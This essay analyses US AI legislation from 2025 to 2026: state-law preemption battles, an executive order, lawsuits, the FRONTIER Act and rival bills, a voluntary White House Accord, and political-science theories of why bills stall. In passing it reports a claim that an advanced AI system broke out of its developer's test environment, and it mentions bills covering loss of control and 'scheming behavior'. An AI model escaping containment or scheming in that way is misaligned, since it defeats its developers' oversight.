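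The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was. Cruz himself voted to remove it, presumably because he knew he had lost. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus were opposed, four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium. Still, Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that many senators worried about overriding states on child safety and copyright, and that Republican governors had campaigned against the measure.

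The moratorium failed because its supporters' own party was split and they could not hold a majority, not because of a special veto point. They had already found a way around the filibuster. The timing mattered for AI safety because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had been signed yet. Under the House text, California and New York could have enacted those laws but not enforced them until 2035. Under Cruz's text, the states would have had to weigh the laws against broadband money.

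### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again that November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the House was "looking at" adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to pass a single federal standard, in that bill or another. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) described Republicans as "again shopping" the language. Republicans had not settled on a text, so it is unclear exactly which laws it would have blocked. According to Lima-Strong, the text would probably have had to be narrower than the summer's versions.

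The defense bill can be filibustered, so with 53 Republican senators, supporters needed at least seven Democrats. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised that "we will block it". Some Republicans also still opposed it. In early December, Scalise said leaders would look for another bill to carry the provision, and the text that House and Senate negotiators published a few days later left preemption out.

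Members never voted on adding the override to the defense bill, so nobody can say how much of the failure was due to Democrats and how much to reluctant Republicans. The episode does show a limit to using must-pass bills. They work well for small measures that few people oppose, but a disputed measure puts the whole bill at risk, and leaders who need the defense bill passed by the end of the year have good reason to drop the measure.

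### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, days after the defense text came out, Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he called on Congress to create "a minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against the "most onerous and excessive" state AI laws in the meantime.

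A president can tell agencies to sue, to write rules within their existing powers, and to attach conditions to grants where Congress allows it, but he cannot cancel a state law. Only a federal statute, a valid federal rule or the Constitution can override one, and a court decides if the state disagrees. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument within days of the order, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order's wording is largely consistent with his view, since it calls for legislation and limits the loss of broadband money to what federal law permits.

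Its main steps have moved slowly.

| Step | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state laws | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by June |
| Loss of some broadband money for listed states | Notice due 11 March 2026 | Cannot apply to a state until the list names it |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state rules | 90 days after the list | Clock had not started by June |
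| FTC statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Draft released for comment 1 July |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Framework published 20 March |

The FCC step is the most direct threat to laws like SB 53, because a federal disclosure standard would cover the same subject. But the FCC regulates communications, and Congress has probably not given it power over AI models. Trump also told the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. X successfully challenged AB 587 on the same grounds.

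The FTC's theory is narrower. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so if a state law makes a company alter an AI model's truthful answers, the company arguably cannot obey both laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory is right, it would hardly affect the frontier safety laws, which do not dictate what a model tells its users.

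### What the litigation task force has done

The Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) created the task force and made challenging state AI laws its "sole responsibility." The department has since taken sides in two cases, both started by xAI, but it is not clear that the task force ran either of them. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that when the department moved to join the case against Colorado on 24 April 2026, it was asked whether this was part of the task force's work and did not immediately answer.

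In the Colorado case, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the law's requirement to prevent even unintended discrimination by AI in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring, and to its exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until a court had ruled on xAI's request to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The court did not rule, because Governor Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

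The administration could fairly call that a success, though it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's draft statement still targeted the old law in July, after Colorado had repealed it.

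Minnesota has defended its law in court and has done better so far. The law allows fines of $500,000 per violation against companies whose AI tools let users make nude images of real people. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect. The Justice Department did not join this case but filed a statement supporting xAI that cited Trump's order. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one and would cover a fake picture of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

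In early September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had waited too long to sue, but also called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026). Klasfeld (2026) called the ruling a defeat for the Justice Department as well as xAI (*Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). The ruling is preliminary, and xAI could still win.

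The Minnesota case was an awkward choice for an administration that wanted votes in Congress. Trump's order had promised that his legislative proposal would leave state child safety laws alone, but that promise did not bind the Justice Department, and Minnesota's law also protects adults. Still, senators who feared that preemption would shield companies from laws against sexual deepfakes could now cite the federal government's argument against such a law.

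Neither case concerns the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The order also does not seem to have deterred states much. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after Trump signed the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, often with narrower bills than those governors had rejected before.

### Child safety in exchange for preemption

In its March 2026 framework, the White House again asked Congress for a minimally burdensome national standard, with little result. By June it was negotiating a package that offered child safety legislation in return for limits on state AI laws. Its chosen partner in the Senate was Blackburn, who had ended the previous year's deal, citing the lack of federal protections.

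Her office told reporters that the package would include KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. It also promised no "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". That ruled out a repeat of the House moratorium, but the package could still override laws like SB 53. As of 12 June there was no agreement and no bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

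White House officials met conservative family groups and, separately, companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. The family groups and the companies wanted different halves of the package. Zweifel-Keegan also said that relations between Blackburn and Cruz had been cool since their deal collapsed, and that House Republicans agreed on little about what an AI bill should contain. In the Senate, John Thune warned that many members were concerned about "not trampling state's rights". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, supported action on AI but saw little time for it in the calendar. He may also have expected better terms after the election.

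The White House was also offering child safety legislation in exchange for AI preemption, but the two chambers could not agree on that legislation. When the House passed the KIDS Act at the end of June, it left preemption out. No version of the trade is known to have reached a vote in either chamber. Unlike the moratorium, the trade fell apart in negotiations, and no single senator or vote ended it.

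### Fifty sets of rules or none

The main argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Trump's order called state regulation "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and said it was hardest on start-ups. Supporters of preemption also argue that a few large states end up setting rules for the whole country, including people who had no vote on them, and that the burden could cause American companies to lose their lead over China.

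The patchwork argument works better for some AI laws than others. Rules on chatbots, hiring and insurance vary a good deal between states and can affect small firms. The frontier safety laws are a poor example of a patchwork because their texts are very similar and their revenue thresholds exempt most start-ups from the full duties. Where these laws differ, as on audits, a large developer can follow the strictest version everywhere. Compliance would cost more if states stopped copying each other, as Massachusetts has threatened to do.

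Opponents of preemption reply that Congress has passed no general safety duties for AI developers, so overriding the states would remove the only binding ones. States could also lose investigative powers. While the White House was negotiating in June, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI, and Tech Times used the case to illustrate the enforcement powers a deal might put at risk. The extent of the loss would depend on the wording, since even the House moratorium exempted laws that apply to everyone.

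Many opponents of preemption would accept it in return for a strong enough federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell, for example, opposes it if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The 2025 moratorium was especially hard to defend as a trade of this kind because it offered no federal standard. Lima-Strong contrasted it with the long debate over data privacy, in which Republicans and some Democrats wanted a federal law to replace state laws.

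### After the November 2026 elections

Preemption bills are still pending in the current session, but none appears close to a vote. The leading one is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In a June draft, they had proposed overriding state laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. On 19 November Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law is "more protective", which courts could have to settle for every law that differs from the federal text.

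In the new Congress, Democratic leaders can refuse to schedule a vote on a moratorium like the one in 2025, and Trump can veto a federal standard he considers too strict. Democrats alone will not have the votes to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that this could push the two sides towards a light federal law. They could just as easily do nothing, which would leave the state laws in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is possible.

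## Frontier AI safety bills before Congress

The most detailed frontier AI safety bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would combine much of what California, New York and Illinois require with two federal powers. A federal official would license outside bodies to assess the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a dangerous model. In return, the bill would override most of the three states' rules. Other members have introduced or drafted competing proposals, some stricter and some much narrower, and none has become law.

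### From the June draft to the July bill

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the first version, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, in early June 2026. It covered far more than frontier safety. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it incorporated several existing bipartisan bills on subjects including fraud, AI education and the energy efficiency of data centres. One of those bills would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

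The draft's rules for frontier developers borrowed heavily from state laws. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the aim was to turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into nationwide standards. But the draft would also have stopped states for three years from enforcing their own laws on AI development.

That clause attracted most of the opposition. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*). More than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, wrote to Congress on 16 June demanding the clause's removal, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). One safety group argued instead that the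 plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 23 July three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he had supported the first draft so that it could be improved, and added, "that process worked." Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed something that could pass.

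The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause but removed its three-year limit. They also dropped the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called these the best part of the June draft. The advocacy group ARI complained that the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. This slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government. But an employee who reported one would have no new protection against being fired, and other violations of the law could not be reported this way.

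The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September.

### Who would be covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
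|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A public safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of internal risks; registration |
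| Very large frontier developer | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The introduced text misprints the computing threshold as 10 multiplied by 26, but Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.

The spending test partly fixes a problem with the state laws, which impose their full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer that had raised billions from investors but earned just $20 million a year would avoid most of the duties in California but would count as a large frontier developer under the federal bill.

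The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect smaller companies if ordinary models come to need more computing power. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### Frameworks and incident reports

The federal bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as the three states do. Its definition of catastrophic risk is also close to the states'.

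The federal framework rule could be stricter, however. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. In Illinois, a company can make its audit easier to pass by promising very little. The federal minimums would limit that if the Under Secretary made them specific enough.

The bill also defines incidents more broadly than the states do. It would require a report whenever a developer lost control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, and after any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which California said fell below its reporting threshold, would probably have required a report. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that agents it could still switch off were still under its control.

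Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week, and that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under her bill, however, companies would report incidents to the government in confidence, and the Under Secretary would send Congress and the president anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028.

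The fines would be much heavier than those in state laws. A developer of any size could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that published its framework 30 days late could therefore owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

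### Licensed assessors

Large developers would undergo a yearly audit, much like the one in Illinois, in which an outsider checks whether the company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary would also assess whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough.

An applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. A licence holder could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

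The assessment would work as follows:

1. The developer gives the assessor access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and recommended corrections.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about them.
4. Within another seven days, the assessor gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
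5. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide by regulation when a developer must take corrective action, and does not itself require the developer to carry out the assessor's recommendations. If the regulations were weak, a developer could avoid a fine by replying on time, even if it declined to fix the problem. The government would still receive the assessor's criticism, and the public would see a redacted version.

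The standard the assessor must apply could also be permissive. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion, and on a simple reading the model would pass if its expected benefits exceeded that. A developer could easily forecast benefits that large, and most of them might go to its customers and shareholders while everyone bore the risk. An assessor could reject such a calculation, but the definition does not clearly require this.

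Assessors would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. An injured person would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, most organisations might refuse the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But the protection also removes a reason to be careful, so the licensing official's supervision matters more.

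In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, director of U.S. policy at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. The trade group NetChoice had already objected to the June draft's audits, which also relied on licensed organisations.

All this depends on an office that the bill barely establishes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that a single line among the definitions creates the position of Under Secretary. The introduced bill authorises no general budget for the office, and its fees cover only the cost of registering developers, not of writing the rules or supervising assessors.

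### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict the release, internal use or further training of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". With this power to ban a model temporarily, the bill goes further than modest bills usually do.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip both if the danger was too urgent. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

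Except on constitutional grounds, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. That would let the government act before a dangerous model spread, but it could also let an administration shut down a disfavoured company's product for weeks on thin evidence.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not, for example, use export controls to avoid the hearing and the time limits. Industry would gain some predictability, but the government would lose flexibility if the new process proved too slow.

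### Preemption and the November revision

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how businesses use AI, set rules for their own agencies and enforce laws that apply to every industry.

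Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so Connecticut's law and that part of SB 53 would probably survive. A ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, like the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act, is not obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or reports. A state might therefore be unable to require a safety report but still able to forbid a release, which the sponsors probably did not intend.

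Timing is a more immediate problem. The bill's preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. During that year, large developers might have no enforceable duty to follow a safety framework. Congress could close the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

On 19 November, sixteen days after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The main change is her move to floor preemption.

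A floor would answer the main objection from safety advocates and state legislators, but would somewhat weaken the bipartisan deal behind the bill. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Obernolte's office promoted the "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Under a floor, developers would face new federal duties and might still have to meet different state ones. The revision probably makes the bill more attractive to Democrats in the next Congress, but gives Republicans and companies less reason to support it.

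### Competing proposals

A different bipartisan group in the House took the same position on state laws that day. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties, and create a targeted power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

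Maloy's support shows that some Republicans will accept a floor. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, had failed earlier in the year. The SAFE AI Act was still only an outline, and Beyer said the three were seeking advice on its text.

Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead sponsor, have a stricter bill in the Senate, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to begin testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for signs of "adverse AI incidents". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* lists loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and "scheming behavior" among these incidents. Some tests would be classified. A developer that refused to take part could not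 deploy its model, which makes the bill closer to licensing than the FRONTIER Act is. Direct government testing would prevent companies from choosing their own auditors, but the department would need enough experts to test every frontier model.

Marsha Blackburn has proposed applying KOSA's central idea to AI. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care under which AI developers would have to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users. A duty to users suits cases such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm better than it suits catastrophic risks, because most victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would never have used the model. The phrase "duty of care" could also revive the dispute that has kept KOSA from becoming law.

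Less is publicly known about two other efforts. Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague, Moran, have a bill on shutting down AI systems. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune has held talks with Amy Klobuchar. The talks matter mainly because Thune controls the Senate schedule until January, and Democrats will need Republican votes after that.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic wrote its own bill and circulated it to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and safety advocates reacted angrily. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue the order first and defend it later. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not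 precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim added that the draft might even make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under current law, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. California's experience partly supports this last prediction, since the state has not yet closed the gaps in SB 53.

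There is a reasonable case for involving a judge before the government blocks a model. Judicial review makes it harder for an administration to punish a company for political reasons, and courts can issue emergency orders within hours when the evidence is clear. But evidence about a new model's dangers will often be technical and incomplete, and a judge who is unsure may let the release go ahead. Anthropic also has an interest in whether a judge is involved, because the blocked models could be its own.

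### Three objections in September

Senators tried to pass smaller AI bills by unanimous consent in September 2026. Rand Paul objected to the AI Emergency Button Act from fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana. Ted Cruz objected to a bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. A deepfake bill was blocked the same month.

These failures reveal little about how many senators support AI legislation, but they show that even a narrow bill can fail on the fast route. Paul belongs to the sponsor's party, so partisanship alone cannot explain his objection. A bill as long as the FRONTIER Act would have almost no chance of passing this way. It would need floor time, or a place in a must-pass bill whose negotiators would accept a dispute over state laws.

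### The White House Accord

While these bills were pending, the administration obtained voluntary commitments directly from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

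The Accord could take the place of a law. Members of Congress who dislike regulation can now say that companies are already being audited, and companies can offer their cooperation as a reason to wait. But a voluntary promise carries no statutory fine, and a company or a future president could abandon it. In a discouraging precedent, seven AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023, and Congress did not turn them into a statute. Congress might have done nothing even without those commitments.

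The Accord could also make a law easier to pass. If six large companies hire auditors and work to common standards, trade groups will find it harder to argue, as they did in Illinois, that audits are premature, and Congress will have a tested model to copy. SB 53 likewise required developers to publish much of what the leading ones already published. Companies that have already paid for audits may also want a law that makes their competitors do the same.

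The January standards would give Congress something to write into law if they were specific and came with published results. If they left each company to decide what counted as adequate, they would add little to the frameworks that companies already publish.

### What changes on 3 January 2027

H.R. 9925, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Lieu–Moran bill and the bills blocked in September will expire when the current Congress ends unless they become law first. The SAFE AI Act outline, Trahan's revised summary and Anthropic's draft will not expire, because they are not yet bills.

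Expiry will set back the FRONTIER Act less than it will KOSA, which will lose a committee approval. Trahan would have had to put a new text before the House anyway to make the November changes, and she can start with that version in a new Congress. The bill will lose its number and committee referral, and it may lose some of its Republican sponsors.

Democrats will control the committees in both chambers. Frank Pallone is in line to replace Brett Guthrie as chair of House Energy and Commerce, and Maria Cantwell to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce. Pallone and Cantwell have both criticised federal bills that they thought would weaken state protections or lawsuits. The chairs will decide which AI bills get a hearing and what text the committees start from. In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, the party's own AI framework would probably become the main basis for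 legislation, instead of Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Trahan's move to a federal floor may have been an attempt to bring the deal and the framework closer together.

Unless senators vote to change the filibuster, Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass a contested bill. President Trump could also veto it. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto.

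Trump's administration would also carry out whatever Congress passed. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, his Commerce Secretary would choose the Under Secretary who licenses assessors and would decide when to suspend a model. Some Democrats may hesitate to give this administration that much power over AI companies, even if they want the duties in the bill. They could require Senate confirmation for the Under Secretary or give courts an earlier role, but stronger checks would slow emergency orders.

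The duties in New York's law and the first stage of the Illinois law take effect two days before the new Congress meets, so a federal bill that overrides them will have to cancel rules that companies are already following.

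## Where the bills stopped and what amendments removed

The bills described so far stopped at very different points. The lost provisions in the table include those that sponsors dropped between versions of a bill.

| Measure | Furthest stage | Who stopped or reshaped it | Main provisions lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest Ads Act | Passed the House in 2019 inside a larger bill | Senate Republicans | None known | Not enacted |
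| PATA | Referred to committee | Senate Commerce Committee, by inaction | Section 230 penalty; new FTC office | Pending |
| KOSA | Passed the Senate in 2024 | House Republican leaders | State enforcement of the duty of care; in the House version, the whole duty | Pending in two rival texts |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Signed | House, by inaction in 2024 | None known | Law since May 2025 |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate twice | House Republican leaders | None known | Pending |
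| California AB 587 | Signed | State Senate, then the Ninth Circuit | Internal guidelines; later, reports on content categories | Partly in force |
| Colorado SB 25-086 | Passed both chambers | Governor Polis | Whole bill | Vetoed |
| California SB 1047 | Passed both chambers | Governor Newsom | New regulator; most penalties before harm; then the whole bill | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Signed | Legislature, after industry opposition | Audits; cover for contractors; 90% of the maximum fine | Law |
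| New York RAISE Act | Signed, then replaced | Governor Hochul | Deployment ban; broad incident definition; 90% of the maximum fines | Law, effective January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed | Legislature, lightly | Some duties delayed by a year | Law, effective from January 2027 |
| 2025 moratorium on state AI laws | Passed the House | Senate | Whole clause | Dead |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Its own sponsors | Whistleblower protection | Pending |

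Governors vetoed or rewrote three of the six state bills, while none of the federal measures reached a presidential veto. The contrast is partly a selection effect, because state bills that die in committee attract little attention. It still suggests that sponsors face different obstacles at the state and federal levels.

### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. A new law can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of such laws the "winset", and a small winset makes policy hard to change.

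Adding players or increasing the distance between their positions tends to shrink the winset. Less intuitively, the theory also claims that a chamber whose members think alike is harder to move than one with scattered opinions, because scattered members can form many different majorities, and one of those majorities may favor a change.

The number of approvals a bill needs explains little about whether it passes. KOSA and the TAKE IT DOWN Act both needed the House, the Senate and the president, but only the TAKE IT DOWN Act became law. A bill in California, New York or Illinois also needs two chambers and a governor, yet states enact AI bills far more often than Congress does.

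The distance between the two chambers' positions explains more. Both chambers accepted the same text of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but KOSA's Senate sponsors and the House Republican leaders each seem to prefer no law to the other side's bill. Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. If each side can block the other, neither bill can become law, however large its majority in one chamber. A third text might be acceptable to both sides, but nobody has found one.

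PATA and the DEFIANCE Act are harder for the theory to explain, because the full House has never voted on either. Tsebelis allows for this by treating some individuals as veto players in practice, such as a chair of the Senate's armed services committee who blocked both a nomination by the first President Bush and a policy of President Clinton. He also includes powerful interest groups, but admits that such cases are "quite idiosyncratic". This describes the stalled bills well enough but doesn't help much with prediction, because if anyone who blocks a bill is labeled a veto player afterward, no failure can count against the theory.

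### The pivotal legislator

Keith Krehbiel (1996) argued in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* that supermajority rules cause gridlock whether or not one party controls the whole government. His later book, *Pivotal Politics*, identifies the deciding legislator as the one whose vote ends a filibuster or overrides a veto.

The model places legislators on a line, for example from those who want the least regulation to those who want the most. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture by Magazinnik at MIT, gives the order of moves. The legislator in the middle proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The senator with the deciding vote on a filibuster then blocks the bill or lets it proceed. If it proceeds, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

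Suppose the strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 10, the current law is at 3, and the middle senator wants 6. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill needs the support of the 41st senator, counting from the one who wants the least regulation. If that senator's ideal is 4, the strictest bill that can pass is at 5, which is as far from 4 as the current law is. If the current law were already at 4, no stricter bill could pass, even though a majority wanted one. If it were at 0, the 41st senator would accept anything up to 8, so the middle senator's preferred bill at 6 could pass.

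The example also predicts that bills will be weakened, since sponsors must give up whatever the deciding player will not accept. This fits the state AI bills well. Newsom was the deciding player on SB 1047 because its supporters lacked the votes to override him. After he vetoed it, its sponsor returned with a weaker bill, SB 53, which he signed. Hochul's position similarly limited how strong the RAISE Act could be. But a sponsor who knew exactly what Newsom would accept would have written something like SB 53 in the first place, so the model can explain the veto only if the sponsor was unsure of Newsom's position or willing to lose.

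In Congress, the model helps explain why preemption stayed out of the 2025 defense bill, which needed Democratic votes in the Senate. It also fits the huge majorities for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because Krehbiel expects a law that breaks gridlock to have large, bipartisan support. It cannot explain KOSA's failure, because the Senate passed that bill almost unanimously in 2024, so the senator with the deciding vote clearly favoured it.

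Colorado also fits the model poorly. SB 25-086 passed the state House with enough votes to override a veto, but members avoided the override vote. Many were probably reluctant to defy a governor of their own party, and the model doesn't include parties. Magazinnik lists this among the model's simplifying assumptions, along with opinions that vary along a single line, no interest groups, and no control by leaders over what reaches a vote.

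### Leaders who prevent a vote

The third theory concerns who decides which bills reach a vote. *Setting the Agenda*, Cox and McCubbins's study of the U.S. House, argues that a majority party gets most of its power from making that choice. A committee chair can refuse to hold a hearing on a bill, the Rules Committee can refuse to set the terms for debating it, and the Speaker can delay it. Members could in principle overrule these decisions, but doing so usually takes too much time and effort.

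This is also Cox and McCubbins's answer to Krehbiel. Even if party leaders could not change any member's vote, they could still shape the law by keeping some issues off the floor. Cox and McCubbins expect leaders to avoid issues that divide the party, because members depend on the party's reputation at elections and leaders need a majority to keep their posts.

KOSA fits this pattern closely because House leaders have never let the full chamber vote on its duty of care. The DEFIANCE Act also fits, particularly if leaders held it back to deny its Democratic sponsor a victory.

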